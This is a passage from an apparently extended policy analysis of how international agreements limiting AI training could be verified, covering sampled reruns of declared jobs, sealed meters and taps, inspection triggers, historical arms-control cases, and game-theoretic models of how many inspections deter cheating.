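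This calculation optimistically assumes that a check exposes forbidden work whenever it lands on some. The same program can give slightly different results when it runs twice on AI chips, and even the slightest difference produces a completely different hash. Training is also harder to repeat than answers to users' questions, because thousands of chips work together on one job and the checking computer would be much smaller. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only the use of finished models.

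Random checks also work only on what the host has recorded. A sealed power meter can help reveal gaps in those records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests adding such meters, among other devices, to existing data centres. If the recorded jobs explain only 60 per cent of the electricity that the chips used, something is missing from the records, although the meter can't show what.

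AI systems that use the internet while they work create a more serious gap. Harack and colleagues say their scheme can't verify such work by itself, because these systems can send and receive data through outside tools, and they think the problem may have no solution. Research agents often work this way. An agreement might have to restrict their internet access before their work could be verified, which would add to the burden on honest companies.

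### From a mismatch to a visit

Suppose the check on 3 March fails. The host's account of that work must be wrong or incomplete. A disk may have corrupted the file, an engineer may have forgotten to record a software update, or the host may have submitted a permitted job in place of a forbidden one. The inspectorate would first check more work from the same week and compare it with the power readings. A fault is plausible if one check in twenty fails, but if nearly all of them fail for a month, the inspectorate should send inspectors.

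Inspectors would check the seals, find the original files, and ask the engineers what happened. They might still need to judge code that the host refuses to show them. For this, Harack and colleagues suggest a human assessor who works inside a neutral data centre, sees only what the host has agreed to reveal, and sends out only a yes or no for each judgement.

But the assessor would still remember the code afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider barring assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years, or even making them live in isolation. They think isolation would be unworkable in most cases, but might keep it for a dispute that could otherwise end the agreement. Isolation would also make recruitment harder.

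### Which agreements this could check

Harack and colleagues ask which agreements states could verify today, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. Agreements to pool resources for a joint project are verifiable today. So are agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules on what data centres compute, including limits on large training runs, would become verifiable only after those five years. Joint detection of computing emergencies might also become verifiable by then. Rules on AI weapons would remain difficult to verify, partly because no army wants to expose the details of a weapon it relies on.

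They think a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider and more reliable coverage would take one to three years of intense work. The neutral data centre is crucial to this, but they admit it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build one that is secure enough.

They also make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
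- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even very sensitive uses in detail.

These conditions are pessimistic about how much states would have to verify, but the timetable depends on hopes about what the tools could do. The assumption about small data centres would also make the work harder for a small inspectorate, because each centre would need seals, taps and occasional visits, and the list of sites could grow far beyond 93.

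For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, and the army could then take it anywhere while the container's instruments kept sending data. The other side could check what the chips were doing without knowing where they were. This would be better than the small exemption discussed earlier, under which nobody outside sees what military chips run. However, the army might have to bring a container back for reinspection whenever something inside broke, and the container's data might reveal its location. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

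### Inspections that need no accuser

In the example above, the inspectorate decided when to send people. Many governments would want to make that decision themselves, and they may then be reluctant to request inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. An agreement that relies on governments to accuse each other could therefore fail in the most important cases.

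Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would rely mainly on a global monitoring network. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities and go elsewhere when a member asks or the data look odd. Some anomalies in compute use would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. The proposal came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, at which about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on past treaties.

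For the 100,000-chip hall, the rule might require inspectors to come within a week if a tap stops sending data for six hours, or if a tenth of the electricity use can't be matched to recorded jobs for three days. These numbers are only illustrations, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the real ones to later work. Agreeing on the thresholds in advance would make it harder for a host to call an inspection political, since every member would have accepted the same rule before anyone knew whom it would affect.

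However, an automatic trigger doesn't guarantee that inspectors get in. The host can blame a faulty sensor or refuse entry, and other governments then have to decide whether to confront it. They could at least point to a broken rule instead of revealing what their spies had found. Automatic triggers also suit an agreement with many members better than one between the United States and China, where the inspectors would work for the rival government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that institutions have used remote monitoring far more than states inspecting each other have, but that difference reflects habits and budgets and isn't evidence about whether automatic triggers would work.

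### How many visits remain

Harack and colleagues see three reasons to send inspectors: to check all the hardware at the start, to recheck parts of it after repairs or when the other side raises a challenge, and to make random inspections where some checks are possible only on site.

Installation would overwhelm a small inspectorate at the start. If five inspectors spend five days at each of the 93 sites, it takes 2,325 inspector-days, more than four and a half years' work for the team in the reference case. Even this is optimistic for the largest sites. To check every chip in the 100,000-chip hall in that time, each inspector would have to look at 4,000 a day, or about eight a minute. The Oxford timetable of one to three years would therefore require many more people at first, though some could be temporary.

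Repairs might then take up more of inspectors' time than suspicious readings. AI chips fail fairly often, and someone who opens a sealed rack to replace one could also change something else. If 3 per cent of chips need replacing each year, the 100,000-chip hall would replace about eight a day, and an inspector who had to watch would need to be on site almost every day. The owner could instead leave broken chips switched off and replace them four times a year. At most about 750 chips would then be waiting at any time, though a single broken chip can also put its neighbours out of use.

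The estimate below assumes that two inspectors stay for two days on each visit. The frequencies are illustrative.

| Reason for visit | Visits per site per year | Visits to 93 sites | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 4 | 372 | 1,488 |
| Random checks of seals and instruments | 0.5 | 46.5 | 186 |
| Readings that remote checks can't explain | 0.5 | 46.5 | 186 |
| Total | 5 | 465 | 1,860 |

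The total is nearly four times the 500 inspector-days in the reference case, and those 500 would cover only about 25 sites. Without the repair visits, all 93 sites would need only 372 inspector-days, which the small team could provide. Whether the small team is enough therefore depends largely on whether the host's technicians can replace parts on camera with no inspector in the room. Harack and colleagues would have an inspector oversee such work, and say that how much this would slow the data centre down still needs to be studied.

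False alarms could also make the estimate wrong, because it allows only one visit per site every two years for unexplained readings. If each site produced one odd reading a month, remote checks would have to resolve 23 out of every 24. Many would have ordinary causes, such as a lost file or a broken sensor. But if inspectors use up their visits on broken sensors, they have none left for a real violation, and a host that wants to cheat has little reason to keep its sensors in good repair. Automatic triggers would make this worse if the inspectorate could not choose which alarms to follow up.

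### Equipment that neither side trusts

Each government will distrust equipment the other has built. The host may fear that a tap is stealing its data, and the inspectorate may fear that the host has altered the tap to miss something. Cankaya suggests that the inspecting side supply the tap and that the host put a simple optical splitter on its outgoing cable. The splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends but doesn't let the host change any of it. The host can then calculate the same hashes from its own data to confirm that no secrets are leaving.

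This works because a tap's function is simple. There are also encouraging precedents. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic, and German authorities have approved a network card built on the same type of chip for use with secret NATO information. But the owner of a stock exchange controls the building and has an interest in accurate records, whereas at an AI data centre the party that might cheat would control the doors, the guards and the electricity.

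The computer that repeats sampled work is much harder to protect, because it would handle complete models and code. Harack and colleagues write that the main security problems of a neutral data centre have no publicly known robust solution, and that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing is secure against every attack a state could mount. If one side broke into this computer, it could steal the other's models or make a forbidden job pass the check. A cautious government might therefore accept the taps but refuse the reruns, which would leave the inspectorate with a reliable record of traffic that it couldn't read.

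Experts disagree widely about whether such hardware can work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The discussion behind that report included the optimists Harack, Trager and Scher.

Few people are available to build the system so far. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on a minimal version, with declared work, devices outside the chips, and a closed group of computers for checking. They were still planning demonstrations and were short of specialists and money. In his April 2026 note on taps, Cankaya still listed a working prototype among the next steps, though he thought ready-made parts would be enough for a small one. A successful prototype would show that the parts work together,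 but not that they can resist an intelligence service with months of access to the building.

China's absence from this work may cause the longest delay. Cankaya reports that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. Beijing is unlikely to accept a sealed American device just because American researchers call it safe, and its own engineers would need time to take one apart. Harack and colleagues suggest that teams from rival states develop the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or that developers publish the designs and offer large prizes to anyone who finds a flaw. Governments could start on either approach before they agree on any limits. If they don't start early, a timetable of one to three years looks far too short.

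## The case against relying on thin inspection

Twenty visits a year would let foreign specialists into 20 of the world's most valuable buildings and leave the other 73 sites in the reference case unvisited. Sceptics think this serves neither side, because the host governments give up secrets and the inspecting governments still don't know whether anyone is cheating. As inspections that found nothing accumulate, politicians could also present them as proof that the agreement works.

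A record of inspections that found no violations can be weak evidence that a rival is complying. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival uses one of the 93 sites for forbidden training every year, and that inspectors who visit the right site recognise the violation half the time. If the rival is cheating, 20 visits a year would have about an 11 per cent chance of catching it each year, and it would escape detection for three years about 71 per cent of the time. After those 60 visits without a finding, the government should lower its estimate of cheating from 30 per cent to about 23. A minister could truthfully announce that 60 inspections had found no violations, but most listeners would take this as much stronger evidence of compliance than it is.

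Hawks add that governments become attached to agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argued in an August paper that Washington tends to avoid calling out violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps its own promises long after the other side has stopped. The institute had made a similar argument about AI in July (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), claiming that Beijing wants limits on AI because American companies would obey them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compared this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles.

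If China is certain to cheat, that is an argument against any agreement, however many inspectors it has. Versailles is also a poor example of inspection failing. British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of German forces worked, and the British worried about what they would miss once the Allies withdrew it in the 1920s.

A more general reply is that no treaty gives governments complete knowledge. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* points out that the United States and Russia inspected only part of each other's nuclear arsenals under New START, which expired in February 2026. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise counts avoiding worst-case thinking as part of good verification. A fall from 30 to 23 per cent still has value, as long as nobody presents it as a fall to zero. The sceptics' better argument is that the visits also have a downside.

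### Why governments refuse access

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet states rarely agree to stop them. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is only part of the reason. A state could remove the fear by letting its rival look everywhere, but it refuses because a rival who can see everything relevant to compliance also sees much that would help in a war. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off.

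They model two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater could lose if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

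With λ = 0.1, S = 5, k = 0.2 and G = 20, in arbitrary units, the monitoring state needs at least a 29 per cent chance of detection per period. Doubling the prize to G = 40 raises that minimum to 73 per cent. So governments that believe a lead in AI could be decisive need much better monitoring than they would for an ordinary weapon.

The second condition sets an upper limit on access. As the monitoring state learns more, it would do better in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting what it knows than by keeping the agreement. The host won't allow that much access. If the first condition requires more access than the second allows, no agreement is possible. Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in Coe and Vaynman's model and never requires perfect monitoring.

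Inspections that verify compliance can also expose a country's military weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that Britain was safe only while other countries did not know. The great powers did limit large warships between the world wars, because spies and newspapers could follow construction in the shipyards. Limits on aircraft or land forces would have required inspectors, and the powers never agreed on any. A government today might fear that inspections of its data centres would show how little computing power it could mobilise in a crisis.

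Iraq is a more troubling case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to his palaces and to the security service that protected him. Visits that could have cleared Iraq would also have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The inspectors saw too little to reassure Washington, even though they saw enough to frighten the regime, which is the result sceptics expect from thin inspection.

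However, governments can sometimes soften the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The later proposal that led to the 1987 missile treaty allowed intrusive inspection at only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage, so inspectors used their neutron signatures to tell them apart.

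Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. How dangerous inspections seemed therefore depended partly on leaders' beliefs, which could change. If American officials came to accept Choussat and Khoja's claim that rivals already steal most laboratory secrets, they too might find inspections less threatening. Vaynman has since argued that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to agreements, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

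### Where AI data centres fall

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

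Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some of their examples are below.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

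The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose too much about other military and civilian uses of space.

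Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) agrees that general-purpose AI models are highly integrated and mostly hard to tell apart by use. For example, a developer could adapt a medical diagnosis model to sort battlefield casualties. Of the inputs to building a model, Hickey considers compute the most promising to check.

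An AI data centre is easier to identify than an algorithm, but its electricity use doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Military and civilian AI are also highly integrated. Military contractors such as Anduril and Palantir already work with AI companies, so inspectors at a commercial data centre might learn about its military customers. Both variables place a large AI data centre in or near the dead zone.

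This does not settle the matter, because Vaynman and Volpe left methods of production and components such as microprocessors out of their study, and so never tested limits on computing power. A limit on large training runs also applies to military and civilian runs alike, so no one has to tell them apart.

Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have banned all motorised vehicles between the wars, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for their economies. A cap on data centres would also be easier to check, but it would do some of the same economic harm. Requiring companies to declare large training runs would do much less harm, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

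The inspection a technology requires can also change over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in silos, and the United States no longer asked for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think space rockets and missiles had become easier to tell apart.

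Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is encouraging for AI, because governments could require companies to keep training in separate halls and use only slow connections elsewhere. But this would work only as long as the two kinds of hall have different uses. They will become harder to distinguish again if companies can make models much more capable by letting them reason for longer in the halls that serve customers, or can run research agents there.

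### What the compliance data reveal

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that automatic monitoring only partly eases the conflict between access and secrecy. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an American–Chinese agreement under which both sides declare and monitor large training runs. A meter records less than a visiting inspector could see, but he argues that software able to find an undeclared run in the data can also find secrets there.

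Hourly power readings from the 100,000-chip hall could reveal details of the company's work to a rival. If the hall runs at full load for 29 days and then goes quiet, the rival can infer that the company may have just finished a large training run. Short dips might show how often equipment fails, and gaps between runs might show how quickly the company moves from one experiment to the next. Daley adds that a rival could combine the power data with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. It could also store the data until it has a better AI system to analyse it.

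Vaynman raised a related problem in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). A host needs to know what a monitoring device can collect and what it has collected. A camera built to record only at low resolution is more reassuring than one whose owner could secretly increase the resolution. She calls this demonstrable control.

Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A host that fears what its rival might infer will provide less data. The rival then becomes less certain that the host is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access. More access makes the host more afraid. Better analysis can add to this fear because it reveals more from each reading, so improving the instruments could make an agreement harder to reach.

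His remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the answer about compliance must be separable from everything else. A technical body would work out what each monitoring channel could reveal beyond that answer, including through repeated questions or in combination with other data. The agreement would limit how long anyone could keep the data, and the host would get records to check what the inspectorate had collected and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they aren't supposed to see would not be enough.

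For the hall, a filtered meter could withhold its hourly readings and report only once a quarter whether the declared jobs explain the electricity use, which would hide the dips and the schedule. But a 29-day training run could start and finish before the next report. Daley himself warns that detecting a run after the company has trained and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning. Daily reports would solve this, but their timing would reveal more.

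Engineers have made some progress on verifying compliance without exposing secrets. Researchers working on nuclear warhead verification have developed information barriers, which remove sensitive details from a measurement, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects match without showing what either looks like. For AI, *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, describes a scheme in which the two sides' electronics never touch and exchange signals only as light. This makes it harder for a device to steal data, but it doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions from data the host agreed to send.

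Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He considers it unproven that these methods can work for AI computing against a hostile state, and he accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

The leakage may matter less than it seems, because intelligence agencies can already watch power lines and cooling towers, and an agreement adds only what they couldn't have learned otherwise. Daley wants to keep verification, but he wants governments to measure the leaks together before they take fixed positions, so that each new demand for access has to rest on tested evidence.

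### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work and about the treaty's wording.

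As Daley tells it, neither number, three inspections or seven, came from a seismologist. Science couldn't supply one. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and a country hid one test among them. Three randomly chosen inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If the country hid ten tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be about 27 and 53 per cent. Whether four more inspections mattered depended on whether a government feared one test or a series, and on how much risk it would accept. The Soviet government also had to consider what else the inspectors might see.

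Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always find more uncertainty. For example, a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Opponents assumed this would be fairly easy and said any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and keep the work secret. Both sides had technical arguments, but the evidence couldn't settle how much risk was too much. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification.

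The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty signed later in 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them. It left out underground tests, where verification would have required inspectors.

Governments could easily have the same dispute about 20 visits to 93 data centres. They would have to decide how large an undeclared run the inspectorate must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. They would also have to agree when better algorithms had made the threshold obsolete. If they couldn't agree, they might copy the 1963 solution by limiting the size of data centres and not restricting automated research. Like the test ban, such a treaty would be worth having, but it would not cover what many supporters of an agreement fear most.

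The case is weaker evidence against inspections than it looks, because the two sides had other disagreements and might not have reached a treaty even if they had settled on five visits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the problem of enforcing a deal matters only once adversaries are open to one. A government that doesn't want an agreement can block it by demanding more inspections than its rival will accept.

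Technical work can at least remove some excuses. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of joint testing in much shorter cycles.

### Satellites and threats instead of inspectors

Some sceptics of thin inspection would still support agreements, but only ones that limit what states can check by national technical means, such as satellites. The naval treaties between the world wars worked this way, and so did the first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement in the 1970s. A state gives up no new secrets when its rival uses satellites that were already overhead. Agreements without inspectors are also common. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they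 regulate have no oversight.

Satellites could help check a cap on data centres, as the International Energy Agency's tracking of construction suggests, but they would be much less useful for checking a limit on training runs. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A state could then look for harmful effects, such as a cyberattack, without entering anyone's laboratory, but it could respond only after the damage was done.

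*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on threats of sabotage and attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Choussat and Khoja work. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI company Scale AI at the time. The three argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate it. It would spy on the project and then sabotage it, starting with covert interference in training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power supply or bomb the building. Since each side knows this, neither should expect an attempt to dominate the other to succeed. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

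Relying on threats means that no government has to trust another or admit a foreign official, but a threat can deter only cheating that the other side is likely to notice. In Coe and Vaynman's condition, the cheater's loss is weighted by the chance that its effort is detected, so even a terrible punishment does little if the other side can't see the violation. Intelligence agencies might notice a huge new training cluster, but they would find it harder to notice that an existing one had switched from serving customers to automated research. A government that learns of cheating from a spy may also keep quiet to protect the source.

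The greater danger is wrongly concluding that a country is cheating. The United States relied on intelligence and threats against Iraq, and in 2002 its agencies concluded that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing. They based this almost entirely on presumption, since Iraq had hidden such programmes before and they expected to lack direct evidence. The United States then invaded in 2003. A similar mistake about a Chinese or American data centre could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

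Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise part of this problem. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to decide whether to attack based on espionage alone. Even a few inspectors could help, because they would only have to visit the one hall that a rival was considering attacking and check whether it was being used to answer customers' questions.

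## How a small chance of detection can deter

A government considering cheating will weigh the possible gain against the risk of getting caught, so inspectors don't have to make detection certain. A 20 per cent chance of detection may be enough to deter it if the consequences are bad enough. Whether they are bad enough can be calculated from a few quantities.

### The break-even point

Suppose a government gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if someone does. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. With a detection probability of p, its average gain from cheating is

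(1 − p) × g − p × L

The average gain from cheating is zero when p = g/(g + L). If p is any higher, cheating loses more than it gains on average, so a government that calculates this way will comply. This rule simplifies Coe and Vaynman's first condition by leaving out the cost of the secret effort and the chance that it fails.

If L equals g, the detection probability has to exceed 50 per cent. If L is ten times g, just over 9 per cent is enough.

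Inspectors can raise only p, the chance of detection. The loss from being caught, L, depends on how other governments respond, such as by imposing sanctions or by abandoning the agreement and racing ahead themselves. If a government expects them to do nothing, L is close to zero and no number of visits will deter it from cheating.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, include the chance that inspectors overlook a violation in a standard model of inspection. If inspectors recognise a violation with probability r when they are at the right site, the probability of a visit has to exceed

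g / [r × (g + L)]

When r is small, this can exceed 100 per cent. For example, if inspectors recognise only one violation in five, L has to be more than four times g even if they visit every site every year. If the punishment is weaker than that, more visits can't make up for it, and the inspectorate would need better access or better instruments.

### Twenty visits among 93 sites

With the reference case's 20 visits a year, a government that cheats at one of the 93 sites faces a 21.5 per cent chance that inspectors visit that site. If visiting inspectors always recognise the violation, including from records if it is already over, cheating is no longer worthwhile once L is about 3.7 times g. If they recognise it only half the time, L has to be 8.3 times g.

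The table turns the question around and asks how many visits a year would be enough for a given punishment.

| Loss if caught, compared with gain | Detection probability needed | Visits if inspectors always recognise a violation | Visits if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 47 | 93 |
| 2 times | 33% | 31 | 62 |
| 5 times | 17% | 16 | 31 |
| 10 times | 9% | 9 | 17 |
| 20 times | 5% | 5 | 9 |

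Twenty visits are plenty to deter cheating in the bottom two rows but far too few in the top two. Nobody knows which row describes a real government. A government that sees AI as a commercial technology might be near the bottom, since it would risk a lot of trade and goodwill for a modest gain. A government that expects a lead in AI to decide the balance of power could be above the top row.

The odds improve if a government cheats at several sites. With three violating sites, the chance that 20 visits miss all of them is

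73/93 × 72/92 × 71/91 = 48 per cent,

so inspectors reach at least one with a probability of 52 per cent. The government presumably gains more from three sites than from one. But even if it gains three times as much, a loss of about 2.8 times the one-site gain is enough to deter it, compared with 3.7 times for a single site. A government that has to cheat should therefore do it all in one place.

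Capping the size of data centres, so that a forbidden run needs several, makes detection more likely only if the cap reduces the amount of computing at each site without adding many sites to the list. If companies respond by replacing each of the 93 sites with three smaller ones, there are 279 sites, and 20 visits have only about a 20 per cent chance of reaching one of three violators. In that case, the cap doesn't improve detection.

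An agency can also choose between thorough visits to a few sites and quick visits to many. With 465 inspector-days, one inspector could spend five days at every site, which is slightly less inspection time than sending a team of five to each of 20 sites. If a full team recognises half of all violations, the 20 team visits have about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a violation. A lone inspector visiting every site would do better, at 20 per cent, if they recognise one violation in five, but worse if they recognise only one in twenty. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a model by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which one inspector faces two parties, as an agency overseeing the United States and China would. If each extra day of inspection adds less than the one before, the inspector should divide the effort between them. If a little effort achieves almost nothing, the inspector should pick one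 party at random and concentrate on it.

*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) assumes diminishing returns to inspection effort. This is plausible for counting chips, where inspectors learn most of what they need to know from the first 60, but less so for reading a laboratory's code, which an inspector may barely understand after a day. Quick visits would therefore be better suited to checking a cap on chips, and longer visits to checking limits on research.

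All these percentages apply only to sites on the list.

### A few inspections spread over many months

So far the government has made a single decision at the start of the year. In practice it can watch the inspectors and wait for a good moment. Dresher (1962) studied this problem mathematically in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum. In his model, inspectors must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Such models are called inspection games.

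The smallest interesting case has two months and one inspection. The host government can cheat once, in either month, and it knows whether the inspectors have already come. It gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if it cheats in the month the inspectors come. Let p be the probability that they come in the first month.

If the host cheats in the first month, it gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, for an average gain of 1 − 2p. If it waits, then with probability p the inspectors use up their visit in the first month, and the host can safely cheat in the second month and gain 1. Otherwise the visit is still to come, so the host complies and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is therefore p.

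The host will choose whichever is worth more. The inspectors do best by making the two equal:

1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3.

The host can then expect to gain 1/3, compared with 1 if there were no inspections. The inspectors should save their visit for the second month two times out of three, because a visit deters the host only until it is used.

Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a formula for any number of months and inspections. Write n for the number of months, m for the number of inspections, and b for the loss if caught, as a multiple of the gain (L/g). C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. For a host that plans one violation, with m smaller than n, the expected gain as a share of g is

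C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) × bᵐ + C(n, 1) × bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

In the two-month case this is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3 as before. For twelve months and three inspections, with b = 1, it is 165/(1 + 12 + 66 + 220) = 165/299, or about 0.55. With six inspections it is 462/2,510, or about 0.18.

| Inspections of one site in 12 months | Host's expected gain if L equals g | Host's expected gain if L is 10 times g |
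|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |

Doubling the inspections cuts the host's expected gain by about two thirds if L equals g. Raising L to ten times g instead cuts it by more and needs no extra inspectors.

The same formula can be applied to the two governments' argument in 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections of suspicious tremors. With 100 tremors a year, and L equal to g, a country planning one secret test would have an expected gain of 0.94g under three inspections and 0.86g under seven. On these assumptions, choosing seven inspections over three would have barely reduced the incentive to cheat.

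Von Stengel proves that inspectors don't need to know whether the host has already cheated, as they seem to in Dresher's original game. The best inspection plan is the same whether the host intends one violation or several, and whether or not inspectors ever learn about those they missed, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. This is useful for an AI inspectorate, which would not know how many violations it had missed. Proportional penalties are hard to arrange, though, because governments rarely have a finely graded set of punishments ready.

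### Announcing the odds in advance

In the two-month game, the inspectors might skip the visit if they expect the host to comply, because visits cost money and annoy the host. A host that anticipates this is more likely to cheat. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, so the host sometimes cheats and the inspectors sometimes visit.

If inspectors decide freely each time whether to inspect, a harsher penalty therefore need not reduce cheating at all. It may just lead them to inspect less. Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute this odd result to the political scientist George Tsebelis.

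The inspectors can do better by publicly committing to a random plan, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Von Stengel, building on work by Michael Maschler, imagines a roulette wheel that decides each month whether an inspection takes place, with odds that everyone can check. The host then knows that its behaviour won't change the odds. If the odds of an inspection are high enough, the host complies for as long as any inspections remain.

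The benefit can be large. Suppose the inspecting side loses 1 if a violation goes unnoticed and 0.5 if inspectors catch it, since even a caught violation means the agreement has partly failed. Suppose also that L equals g. The inspecting side's expected loss over twelve months is then as follows.

| Inspections in 12 months | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
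| 6 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Three extra inspections remove two thirds of the remaining loss with commitment but barely help without it. Three inspections with commitment are even better than six without, so a small inspectorate has a lot to gain from committing.

A treaty could do this by having both sides watch a lottery for each visit. Continuing to hold the lottery is harder. After five years of visits that found nothing, a finance ministry might well ask why it is paying for them, and a foreign ministry might want to skip one before a summit. The plan works only if the host is sure that neither ministry will get its way.

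Even with commitment, inspectors can run out of inspections. In the table, the 0.55 that remains with three inspections is exactly the chance that inspectors use all three with at least a month left, after which the host can cheat safely. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number. If a site has a 25 per cent chance of an inspection every month, regardless of earlier inspections, it never has a safe month, and cheating never pays if L is more than three times g. But about one year in three would need more than the planned three inspections, so the inspectorate would have to keep some staff in reserve.

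The reference case has a similar flaw, because inspectors visit no site twice in the same year. A company that gets its visit in January can be sure that nobody will come back before the next January. Drawing every visit from all 93 sites, including those already visited, would remove this guarantee. The chance that a given site gets at least one visit would fall only from 21.5 to 19.4 per cent. The inspectorate should also avoid a budget that visibly runs out. If it has made its twentieth visit by October, companies can tell that no site will be visited until the new year.

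### What false alarms do to a small team

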